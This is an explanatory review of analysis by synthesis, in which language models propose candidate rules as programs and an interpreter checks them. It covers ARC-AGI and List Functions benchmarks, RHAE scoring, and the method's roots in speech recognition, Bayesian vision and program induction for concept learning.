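# Analysis by Synthesis in Language Models: Proposing Programs and Testing Them Against Observations

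## The method in outline and the tasks used to test it

In analysis by synthesis, a person or machine explains an observation by proposing a cause, working out what that cause would produce, and comparing the result with the observation. The idea comes from research on speech and vision, and cognitive scientists later gave it a Bayesian form. More recently, researchers have used large language models to do it. The model writes each proposed cause as a short program, and a computer runs it.

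Experiments are needed to tell whether this works better than asking the model directly for the answer. Researchers have mostly studied the method on puzzles and small games with a hidden rule, where nobody can look up the rule and answers are easy to check.

### The loop

The method repeats four steps as needed: proposing a hypothesis, running it to produce a prediction, comparing the prediction with the observation, and keeping, revising or rejecting the hypothesis. A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of the observations, written in words or as a program.

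In a puzzle about lists of numbers, a hidden rule turns [4, 7, 1] into [7] and [2, 9, 3] into [9]. The hypotheses "take the largest number" and "take the second number" both fit these pairs. A third pair, [8, 5, 6] → [8], rules out "take the second number", which would give [5].

The three pairs still don't prove that the rule is "take the largest", because "take the larger of the first two numbers" also gives 7, 9 and 8. Most people would bet against the second rule, but only because they prefer simple rules. A list like [3, 1, 6] would settle the matter, since the first rule gives 6 and the second gives 3. This problem also arises in practice. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, found that about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples of a puzzle still gave the wrong answer on the new case.

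The language model proposes the programs. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* that the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. A search that listed them blindly would therefore go through many useless programs. A model trained on large amounts of text and code is much more likely to propose sensible guesses like "take the largest" early, though they may still be wrong.

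The interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions one at a time, executes programs exactly. Given the Python expression `max(x)` and the list [8, 5, 6], it returns 8 every time, but it cannot come up with the expression.

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write hypotheses in English and turn them into Python programs. An interpreter ran each program on every example. A program that reproduced all the examples was then applied to the new case. If none did, GPT-4 received the error message, or the failed example along with the wrong output, and wrote a revision. If no program had passed every example after a fixed number of rounds, the system used the one that passed the most. It therefore always gave an answer, but sometimes from a program that had failed some of the examples.

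Researchers still build systems this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents (language models that work through a task by running code and reading the results) write and test programs in separate workspaces. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers.

### Induction, transduction and reasoning in text

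Li and colleagues distinguish induction from transduction, a distinction that runs through this literature. The example inputs and outputs are $x_{\text{train}}$ and $y_{\text{train}}$, and the new input is $x_{\text{test}}$. Induction means finding a function $f$ such that $f(x_{\text{train}}) \approx y_{\text{train}}$, then computing the answer as $y_{\text{test}} = f(x_{\text{test}})$. Transduction means producing $y_{\text{test}}$ directly from the examples and the new input, without constructing $f$. Given [3, 1, 6], an inductive system writes "take the largest" and applies it, while a transductive system just outputs [6].

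Only induction allows a check against the examples, because an explicit rule can be run on inputs whose outputs are already known. A transductive answer covers only the new input, whose correct output is unknown. However, Li and colleagues note that transduction always gives an answer, whereas induction sometimes finds no rule that fits.

Analysis by synthesis requires running a proposed rule as well as stating it. This distinguishes the loop from chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write out in text. In chain of thought, a model may propose "take the second number", then write that the second number of [8, 5, 6] is 8 and conclude that the rule holds. The model produces both the guess and the check, so nothing outside it catches the error, whereas an interpreter running the rule would return 5.

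Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters on 100 grid puzzles. GPT-4 answered 17% correctly when asked for the answer directly. It answered 19% correctly when it worked from a hypothesis in text without a program, whether the hypothesis was its own or written by people. When GPT-4 turned the human-written hypotheses into programs, accuracy was 45%. The comparison is not quite fair, since the program version got eight programs per hypothesis and up to three rounds of correction. But extra tries help only if there is a way to pick out the good ones, and running the programs on the examples provided one.

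This distinction is harder to draw for models newer than GPT-4. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) treat a long chain of thought as a kind of program in natural language, and they quote models that notice a conflict with the puzzle and go back over their work. Such a model may well be proposing and checking internally. The remaining difference is whether anything outside the model does the checking.

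### List Functions

List Functions is a collection of puzzles of the kind worked through above, in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another. Two versions are in common use. Wang and colleagues used 250 tasks, each with eight pairs to learn from and eight to test on. Rule and colleagues selected 100 rules and tested 389 people on them, providing a human baseline.

The rules vary a lot in difficulty. One repeats every element, so that [9, 2] becomes [9, 9, 2, 2], and nearly every participant got it within three examples. Another outputs the third, second and first elements, then always the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements, so that [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half the participants never worked it out.

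In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran language models on the same 100 rules under the human protocol. Each task has eleven trials, and on trial $n$ the solver has seen $n-1$ complete pairs and must predict the next output. This shows how many examples a solver needs, as well as whether it eventually succeeds.

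Lists also don't require interpreting a picture, so failures mostly come from difficulty with the rule itself. But Rule and colleagues deliberately chose rules that a small set of programming operations can express, so List Functions favors any method that writes programs.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025). An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and up to ten colours. The tasks require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, not language or factual knowledge.

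The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, counted only one attempt, so comparing scores across studies requires care.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives a miniature example with 2-by-2 grids. Numbers stand for colours, with 0 as the background:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 0]] | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] |
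| [[0, 0], [4, 0]] | [[4, 4], [4, 4]] |
| [[0, 0], [6, 0]] | [[6, 6], [6, 6]] |
| [[0, 0], [0, 8]] | to predict |

The natural rule is "fill the grid with the colour of the one coloured cell". A program that fills the grid with the largest number also fits the examples, even though the colours are numbered arbitrarily. Both programs produce a grid of 8s on the test input, and both get full marks because ARC-AGI scores only the output grid, not the rule that produced it.

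ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format and makes the rules harder. Several rules may interact, each step may depend on the result of the one before, or some feature of the grid may change how a rule applies. In Chollet and colleagues' tests, people took 2.7 minutes on average to complete a task, and each task in the set was solved by at least two people.

For the redesign, Chollet and colleagues also chose tasks that resist brute-force program search, which made the quality of the proposals count for more. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%, and most of the successful ones used variations on brute-force search. They did analysis by synthesis with very crude proposals, trying huge numbers of programs and keeping whatever fitted.

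Official scores on these two benchmarks provide little evidence about the external loop. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs them, by default gives models no code execution and asks them directly for the output grid. To learn what an interpreter adds, researchers have to build the loop around a model and test the combination.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the fixed examples with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action per turn. Each game allows some or all of the following actions: pressing one of five keys, undoing a move and clicking on a chosen cell. Nothing moves between turns. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning.

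ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes one game in which the player carries a symbol around a map and must transform it until it matches another object. A newcomer has to discover all of this by pressing keys, and so must collect observations as well as explain them. Every experiment takes at least one action. Frieder's agents, for instance, test an idea about a game's rules with a short batch of actions, then record in a file whether they have confirmed it or ruled it out.

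There are 135 games, of which 25 are public. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, a catalogue of released results, counts 183 levels in the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that at least two testers finished each game on their first try. Completion rates varied widely, with all ten players finishing one public game and only two of fourteen finishing another. Leading models scored below 1% at launch in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has since reported 99.9% for one model under one set of conditions.

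The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For level $l$ of a game, let $a_l$ be the number of actions the AI took and $h_l$ the human baseline, which is the median count among people who completed the level (the higher of the two middle counts when their number is even). The level score is

$$S_l = \left(\min\{h_l / a_l,\ 1.15\}\right)^2$$

and a level the AI does not complete scores 0. Each level has a weight equal to its number, so the weights of $n$ levels add up to $n(n+1)/2$. If the AI completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, its score for the game is

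$$E = \min\left\{\frac{k(k+1)}{n(n+1)},\ \frac{2\,(S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + kS_k)}{n(n+1)}\right\}$$

The total is the plain average of $E$ over all the games in the set.

Suppose a game has six levels and an agent completes four of them:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.3225 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
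| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.5 + 3.9675 + 1 = 6.4675, and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 6.4675/21, or 30.8%. The other term in the formula caps the score at 10/21, or 47.6%, which has no effect here because the score is already lower.

The published maximum score for a level is inconsistent, which affects level 3. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 1.3225. But elsewhere *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum as 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15. With that lower maximum, the agent in the example would score 28.3%.

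Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so reasoning and tool calls don't lower the score. An agent could write a program that imitates the game, try ten thousand moves inside it, and be scored only on the few it plays in the real game. RHAE therefore rewards agents for replacing actions in the game with computation, which analysis by synthesis makes possible, but it doesn't measure how much computation they use.

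### Public, semi-private and private sets

Anyone can download the public tasks, study them and train on them. This makes them useful for research, since other people can read the programs a system wrote and see where they failed. They are also good enough for comparing two versions of one system, for example with and without an interpreter, as long as the builders tuned neither version more than the other. But a public score alone can't show that a system copes with unfamiliar problems. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released software that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying recorded human moves.

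Tuning can mislead in less obvious ways. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness is the software around a model that controls its prompts, memory and tools. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

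ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private tasks, but it has to send them to a company's servers to test a commercial model. The companies agree not to retain the data, though some risk of leakage remains and grows over time. Scores on these tasks are the best evidence of how the strongest commercial models handle tasks they probably haven't seen.

Only a few trusted parties receive the fully private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to decide its competitions. These tasks give the strongest assurance that a system has not seen them before. But using them means that competition entries like Frieder's must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out the big commercial models.

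Even hidden tasks become less useful as tests when they are reused. Chollet and colleagues estimate that competitors received about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks between 2020 and 2024, and each score leaked a little information about the tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, they matched the public, semi-private and private evaluation sets to within one percentage point of average human accuracy, so that a gap between a system's public and hidden scores would not simply reflect a difference in difficulty.

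Such a gap is harder to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize has given conflicting descriptions of the public games. In the benchmark paper, it describes them as easier than the hidden games for both people and AI, but in its current testing policy, it describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Until ARC Prize resolves this conflict, a public ARC-AGI-3 score is a poor basis for predicting a semi-private one.

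Hiding the tasks also doesn't prevent models from being trained on imitations of them. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual number-to-colour mapping, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC Prize considers this strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the training data. A good score on hidden puzzles may therefore partly reflect practice on similar ones.

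## Where the idea comes from: speech, vision and concept learning

Analysis by synthesis began at MIT around 1960 as a way to recognise speech. Halle and Stevens (1962), in *Speech recognition*, proposed a machine that generates sound patterns internally until one of them matches the incoming sound. Other researchers later turned the idea into a theory of how people see, understand sentences and learn concepts.

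### Recognising speech by generating it

Speech reaches the ear as a continuous sound, but listeners hear a sequence of phonemes, the units that distinguish one word from another, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". Halle explains in *Speech Sounds and Sequences* why cutting the sound into pieces and looking each one up in a table can't always recover the phonemes. The tongue and lips take time to move, so in fast speech they may only approach the position for one phoneme before they have to head for the next, and sometimes they skip a position altogether. The sound then can't be cut into one piece per phoneme.

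Halle's recogniser works in the other direction. It stores the rules by which speakers turn phonemes into sound. A control unit sends candidate sequences of phonemes through these rules, a comparator measures how closely each result resembles the incoming signal, and the control unit keeps the best match. If two sequences match equally well, the machine outputs both. For example, "balm" and "bomb" sound the same in many American dialects, and a human listener without context couldn't choose between them either.

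Trying every possible sequence would take far too long, so Halle added a preliminary analysis that uses rough guesses about the signal to rule out most sequences before the comparison starts. These guesses don't have to identify the phonemes, because the comparator chooses among the remaining candidates. But if the preliminary analysis rules out the right sequence, the comparator never tests it.

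Bell, Fujisaki and colleagues (1961), in *Reduction of Speech Spectra by Analysis-by-Synthesis Techniques*, built a working version for a narrower job. They wanted to measure the resonances of a speaker's vocal tract, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify and that give each vowel its character. A bank of 36 filters recorded how strong the speech was at different frequencies, 120 times a second. The experimenters gave the computer a trial set of resonances, and it calculated the filter readings that such a vocal tract would produce. For vowels, they usually judged the match by the squared error

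$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{24} e_i^2$$

where $e_i$ is the difference in decibels between the real and the calculated reading at filter $i$, after an adjustment for overall loudness. The sum covers the 24 filters up to about 3,050 cycles per second, the range that matters for vowels.

In one of their examples, a trial with the second resonance at 1,770 cycles per second gave an error of 120. The differences were largest around that frequency, which suggested that the resonance was in the wrong place. Moving it to 1,870 reduced the error to 30. The experimenter could see from the total error that the guess was off, and from the pattern of differences which part of it to change.

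Bell and colleagues also automated the adjustments for vowels. The computer varied one resonance while holding the others fixed, kept the value with the smallest error, and moved on to the next resonance, repeating the round until no change reduced the error. For the next moment of speech, it started from the resonances it had just found. This was faster than adjustment by hand, but less accurate. It also needed a roughly correct starting guess, because the squared error was unreliable without one. To find that guess, the computer used a different score, which measured how much the differences fluctuated from one filter to the next.

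Bell and colleagues limit the method to signals from a generator whose properties are known. For vowels, that generator is the vocal tract, whose physics is known. An ARC puzzle doesn't include a comparable description of the possible rules. A general programming language like Python can express almost any of these rules, but it also makes the set of candidates far larger.

The motor theory of speech perception, which Alvin Liberman and others developed in the same period, holds that people perceive speech by identifying the vocal tract movements that produced it. In Halle's model, the listener uses the rules of speech production but doesn't have to move or make any sound. Halle borrows an analogy from the physicist Donald MacKay, that people don't have to generate smells to perceive them. Bever and Poeppel (2010), in *Analysis by Synthesis*, describe the comparison in Halle and Stevens's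 model as a match between abstract codes for phonemes.

Bever and Poeppel report that motor areas become active when people listen to speech, and that temporarily disrupting these areas makes some syllables harder to tell apart. But strokes that damage the motor areas of the frontal lobe generally leave speech perception intact. This is a problem for any theory on which perception requires those areas. It is much less of a problem for Halle and Stevens's theory, because the brain could store and apply the rules elsewhere.

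### The Bayesian form

Choosing the closest match isn't enough when several causes match equally well. Bayes' rule adds how plausible each cause was to begin with:

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $d$ is the data and $h$ is a hypothesis about what produced it. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, $P(d \mid h)$, is the probability that the hypothesis, if true, would produce this data. Running the hypothesis forward helps to estimate the likelihood. The posterior, $P(h \mid d)$, is the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all hypotheses gives the actual probability, but this total is the same for every hypothesis, so ranking them doesn't require it.

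For a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the likelihood is 1 if the output matches the data and 0 if it doesn't. In the list puzzle from the previous section, "take the largest" and "take the larger of the first two numbers" both reproduce the three example pairs, so both have a likelihood of 1. Someone who considered the first rule four times as probable before seeing the pairs should still do so afterward. The pair [3, 1, 6] → [6] would reduce the likelihood of the second rule to 0. One common way to set the prior is to give shorter programs higher probability.

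With noisy data, the likelihood is a matter of degree. If the filter readings in Bell and colleagues' experiment scatter independently around the correct values, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-E/2\sigma^2}$. The hypothesis with the smallest squared error $E$ therefore has the highest likelihood. If $\sigma$ were 3 decibels, reducing the squared error from 120 to 30 would make the observed readings about 150 times as probable.

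Yuille and Kersten (2006), in *Vision as Bayesian inference*, apply the rule to vision, with the image as the data and a description of the scene as the hypothesis. In one example, fragments in an image line up to form the letter B. They could be separate shapes that happen to line up, or the visible parts of a whole B behind a bar. If a black bar is visible over the gaps, a whole B is more probable, since otherwise the alignment would be a coincidence. If no bar is visible, a whole B would have to lie behind a white bar on a white background, so separate fragments are the better explanation. Both explanations can reproduce the image exactly, so the choice between them depends only on their prior probabilities.

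Bayes' rule defines the best explanation without specifying how to find it. Yuille and Kersten point out that Bayesian inference doesn't require analysis by synthesis. So evidence that people combine likelihoods and priors sensibly doesn't by itself show that they generate candidate explanations and compare them with what they see.

### The speed objection

The main objection to analysis by synthesis as a theory of perception is that perception is too fast. Yuille and Kersten themselves cite experiments in which people categorised images so quickly that there seemed to be no time for a verification loop. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that earlier computer implementations were typically too slow for real-time perception.

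Yuille and Kersten reply that the brain doesn't have to start from arbitrary guesses. Simple cues in the image quickly suggest a few candidates, and generation only has to check or refine them. In their illustration, an image contains several bars that could belong to an E, an F or a set of parallel lines. A synthesised F accounts for almost all of the features, so F is the best interpretation.

They also describe a program that analyzes photographs this way. Fast detectors propose changes to the current description of the scene, such as adding a face or splitting a region in two. The program accepts or rejects each change with a probability that depends on how well the new description explains the image. In one photograph, the detectors wrongly proposed a face in the bark of a tree. The program rejected it because a model of the tree explained that part of the image better.

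According to Yuille and Kersten, a person can see an object before any check takes place if the cues are strong enough. This accounts for fast recognition, but it makes the theory harder to test, because fast recognition can be explained by a strong first guess and slow recognition by a guess that needed checking. Researchers need an independent way to tell which images give weak cues before the theory can rule out any result.

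A well-known picture of a Dalmatian against a blotchy background is a plausible example of weak visual cues. People who have never seen it take a long time to find the dog, while those who know it is there see it immediately. This fits the idea that finding a good hypothesis is the slow step, though it doesn't show that the brain generates an image of a dog and compares it with the picture.

Bever and Poeppel make a similar proposal for language. The listener extracts a rough skeleton of the sentence, uses grammar to derive a full sentence that would fit it, and compares the two. English speakers can usually get a first interpretation by assuming that the first noun names whoever performs the action. Passive sentences such as "Athens was attacked by Sparta" break this pattern, and people take longer to understand them fully. Bever and Poeppel adopt an earlier suggestion that people understand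 every sentence twice, once through such shortcuts and once through the grammar, but don't notice because the two are less than 200 milliseconds apart.

Bever and Poeppel also cite an experiment in which researchers recorded electrical activity from people's brains as they watched a face pronouncing syllables. The mouth starts to move before the sound begins, and the more informative its movement was, the earlier the brain's response to the sound peaked. They attribute this to predictions that the brain synthesises from the visible movement. But a learned association between mouth shapes and sounds could also speed up the response, so the experiment is better evidence for prediction than for synthesis.

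Yildirim and colleagues tested a more specific version of the reply on faces. A graphics program draws an image of a face from its three-dimensional shape, surface colouring, pose and lighting. Inverse graphics means recovering these causes from the image. Yildirim and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in a single pass, using images drawn by a graphics program. Training takes a long time, but the trained network can interpret a new face without search.

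The model reproduced the hollow-face illusion, in which the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging towards the viewer. It also matched human judgements and recordings from monkeys' brains better than the standard face-recognition networks that Yildirim and colleagues tested. MIT News reported that the recordings came from regions that respond selectively to faces, and that the researchers took the match as a sign that the primate visual system may be organised like the model.

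Other kinds of network share some of this resemblance to the brain. Neurons in one face region of the macaque brain respond in much the same way to a view of a face and its mirror image. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports the same pattern in ordinary networks trained to recognise objects, without a graphics program. So mirror symmetry on its own is not evidence for inverse graphics.

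The face network also doesn't generate any images when it is shown a new one. Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human brain*, state the hypothesis that the brain works back from the image to the scene in the first few hundred milliseconds of seeing. The face results therefore support the first half of Yuille and Kersten's reply, that a fast guess can recover causes as well as labels. They don't show whether the brain then checks that guess by generating an image from it. In program search, language models make the fast guesses and an interpreter explicitly checks them.

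### Handwritten characters as programs

A hidden rule is closer to a concept than to a perceived face, because it also has to cover examples that nobody has seen yet. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) extended the approach to concepts, using handwritten characters. Its dataset, Omniglot, contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, most of which would be unfamiliar to any one person.

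Lake and colleagues represent each character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the simpler movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins in relation to the others. It includes random variation, so each run produces a different version of the character, much as a person's handwriting varies. The prior comes from other alphabets, which show how many strokes characters tend to have and which movements are common. They call the method Bayesian program learning.

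Given a new image, their system first reduces the lines to a thin skeleton and quickly proposes several ways a pen could have drawn it. It then adjusts the strokes of the most promising proposals to increase their posterior probability. Halle's recogniser likewise makes rough proposals first and matches them in detail afterwards.

In the main test, a person or system saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. People made errors on 4.5% of trials and Bayesian program learning on 3.3%. A convolutional network, the usual kind for recognising images at the time, got 13.5% wrong, and a network designed for this kind of comparison got 8.0%.

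The low error rate shows that a program inferred from a single example of a character can be enough to recognise another example. It doesn't show that people use such programs, since a very different method could make equally few errors. The comparison with the networks is also uneven, because Lake and colleagues gave their system built-in knowledge of how pens draw and recordings of people's strokes to learn from, while the networks learned from images. This knowledge made the method work well on characters but would help little on an ARC puzzle.

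### Reconstructing the rules behind wrong answers

Correct answers reveal little about how someone reached them, because many methods lead to the same answer, but wrong answers can be more informative. In November 2026, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, including Lake, in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that would reproduce the mistakes of people and language models on ARC-AGI-1. Here the researchers themselves do analysis by synthesis, treating the wrong answer as the data and faulty rules that could have produced it as the hypotheses.

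The human answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 participants. LeGris and colleagues removed answers that copied a grid from the puzzle and likely slips, such as grids with only one or two wrong cells. This left 7,402 attempts on 723 tasks, with 6,261 different wrong answers.

For each wrong answer, a language model received the task, the wrong grid and a program for the correct rule, written in a small language of 160 functions designed for ARC. The model proposed 15 altered programs: five with up to two changed lines, five with up to four and five with up to eight. A computer ran each altered program on the test input and kept it if it reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

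This yielded 8,246 programs, which accounted for 3,636 of the 7,402 human attempts, or 49%. LeGris and colleagues also tried a search without a language model, running more than 16 million single-line changes to the correct programs for half of the tasks. This search reproduced 26% of the wrong attempts on those tasks, while the language model's proposals reproduced 52.5%. Reproducing many of the mistakes required several changes at once, and there were too many combinations to search exhaustively.

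In one task, for example, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. In the most frequent wrong answer, the rightmost shape was red instead. That simpler rule gives the right output for the first two examples but not the third.

The programs behind people's mistakes were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on average for the tasks with human-written programs. Some of this difference comes from the method, which can shorten a program but never lengthen it. To measure how much, LeGris and colleagues repeated the procedure with correct answers in place of wrong ones, and those programs were only 5% shorter. The most common type of mistake, at 45%, was to apply the right operation using the wrong feature or value, as in the example of the rightmost shape.

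About 21% of the mistakes LeGris and colleagues could reproduce came from programs that fitted some of a task's examples but not all. Another 2% came from programs that fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test input. The researchers interpret the partial fits as satisficing, or settling for a rule that seems good enough. On the tasks with human-written programs, 41% of the partial fits matched the first example or first few examples, while 17% matched the last ones. This might mean that people stop checking too early, but the researchers note that puzzle designers may simply put the easier examples first.

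For the remaining 77% of reproduced mistakes, the program fitted none of the examples. It seems unlikely that so many people settled on a rule that failed on every example they could check. Some may have had the right rule but misapplied it to the test grid, in which case the program describes that slip. Others may have used a rule that differs from the program but gives the same output.

For the comparison with machines, LeGris and colleagues collected ten answers per task from the open-weight models Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, running the second at three levels of reasoning effort. After filtering, they had 4,166 different errors, counting each setting separately.

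| Model and setting | Correct answers | Wrong attempts reproduced | Extra shortening of error programs | Wrong feature or value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

The last two columns cover only the 56 tasks on which people and every model setting made at least one error. "Extra shortening" is relative to programs fitted to correct answers.

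Like people, the models tended to oversimplify and to pick the wrong feature. The less accurate settings oversimplified more. The GPT-OSS-120B settings differed only in the amount of reasoning, so limited reasoning probably contributes to oversimplification. The stronger models' mistakes were also more likely to fit some of the evidence. On the shared tasks, 47% of Qwen's error programs fitted at least one example, compared with 23% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

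People and models still had difficulty with different tasks. The correlation between their success rates across tasks was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between pairs of model settings. The programs for models' mistakes also contained unnecessary arithmetic more often, while those for people's mistakes more often left out a single drawing or recolouring step. A classifier could tell human mistakes from those of the two model settings that scored below the average human accuracy of 59.9%, but not reliably from those of the two that scored above it.

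A matching program shows that a small change to the correct rule is enough to produce a particular mistake, but not that the person or model used the altered rule. The language model had seen the wrong answer before proposing its changes, so each match is an explanation after the fact, not a prediction. The search also stayed close to the correct program and couldn't add lines, so it would tend to miss rules more complicated than the correct one.

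LeGris and colleagues measured part of this uncertainty by generating 148 errors from known faulty programs. The search, which could change up to three lines, found programs that reproduced all but one of the errors, but it recovered the exact program in only about two thirds of cases. The other matches came from different programs with the same output, and these sometimes implied a different type of mistake. The ambiguity is probably greater for real answers, since nobody knows the original rule or whether there was one. LeGris and colleagues suggest using response times, eye movements and people's own descriptions of their thinking to narrow it down. Researchers could also give the same person a new grid for which the candidate programs produce different outputs.

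## Proposing: how language models generate candidate rules

A computer can run a short program on a few examples in a fraction of a second, but finding a program worth running is hard. The language that LeGris and colleagues used for ARC has 160 functions, so there are $160^5$, or about 105 billion, ways to apply five of them in a row, even before choosing each function's inputs. Python allows many more. Language models make the search manageable because they give some programs a far higher probability than others.

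### A learned prior over programs

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a program's tokens gives the probability that the model would generate that program. The model therefore supplies a prior for Bayes' rule, learned from existing text and code instead of designed by hand.

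*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a model explicitly in this way, in a setting where the solver can ask for more examples. The model writes Python programs that might explain a few given input-output pairs. Programs that give the same outputs on a fixed sample of inputs form a group, and a group's prior is the total probability of its programs. The algorithm then asks for the correct output on the input that should reveal most about which group is right. It stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

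Their analysis puts a number on the value of a good prior. Let $m$ be the prior of the group that contains the right rule, with $m \le 1/2$, and suppose every answer carries at least $\gamma$ bits of information. (An answer carries at least one bit if no possible output had a probability above one half beforehand.) The number of questions $T$ then satisfies

$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma} \log_2 \frac{1}{2m} \right\rfloor + 1$$

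At one bit per answer, the limit is 9 questions if the right group has a prior of one in a thousand, and 19 if the prior is one in a million.

The algorithm can still stop at the wrong group if that group has a higher prior than the right one and fits every answer. Chan and Cotterell found that this is common when they tested six fairly small models on 1,114 Python functions. The group with the highest prior was right far less often than its probability suggested. However, the functions came from programming exercises, and people may not find them the most plausible candidates either. Still, a model's prior can make the search feasible without reliably indicating which candidate is correct.

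A good prior can also greatly reduce the number of candidates. On List Functions, Rule and colleagues' program searched up to 500,000 candidates in a custom language for each new example. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues had GPT-4 propose only five, each an English description paired with a Python program. Shorter descriptions got a higher prior, and running the Python determined the likelihood. This system was far better than the 500,000-candidate search at predicting which of 250 rules people would find difficult. Because this comparison measures resemblance to people rather than accuracy, it doesn't show that five candidates are enough to solve the puzzles.

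### Hypothesis Search

Hypothesis Search (Wang et al., 2023) proposes rules in two steps, first in English and then in Python. GPT-4 received each ARC puzzle as grids of numbers, along with two other puzzles whose rules people had already described. It wrote 64 hypotheses in English, with its settings adjusted to make them vary.

Testing a single hypothesis could cost up to $1.50, so the next step shortened the list. In one version, GPT-4 condensed the 64 hypotheses into eight. In another, a person picked a correct hypothesis if there was one. GPT-4 then wrote eight Python programs for each remaining hypothesis, and the programs were tested and revised as usual.

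Wang and colleagues reported these results on 100 tasks from the public training set of ARC-AGI-1:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without English hypotheses | 23% |
| GPT-4 condenses its 64 hypotheses into eight | 30% |
| A person selects one of GPT-4's hypotheses | 33% |
| People write the hypotheses | 45% |

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but its failures are still informative. On 51 of the 100 tasks, people found no correct hypothesis among the 64 that GPT-4 proposed. On another 16, GPT-4 proposed a correct hypothesis but failed to turn it into a working program. It succeeded at both steps on the remaining 33. Better hypotheses alone would not have been enough, since even descriptions written by people led to a correct answer on fewer than half of the tasks.

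Condensing the list of hypotheses saved money, but the summaries were often vague and sometimes omitted the correct hypothesis. One vague summary was an instruction to extract the coloured shapes and "expand or duplicate them according to the specified pattern", with no pattern specified. GPT-4 still wrote a correct program from it, but Wang and colleagues suspect that vague summaries lowered the score.

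The English step also contributed less on ARC than the table suggests, because the version without English hypotheses did not revise its programs. That version solved 23% of the tasks. The version with eight condensed hypotheses solved 24% before revision and 30% after it, so most of the difference came from revision.

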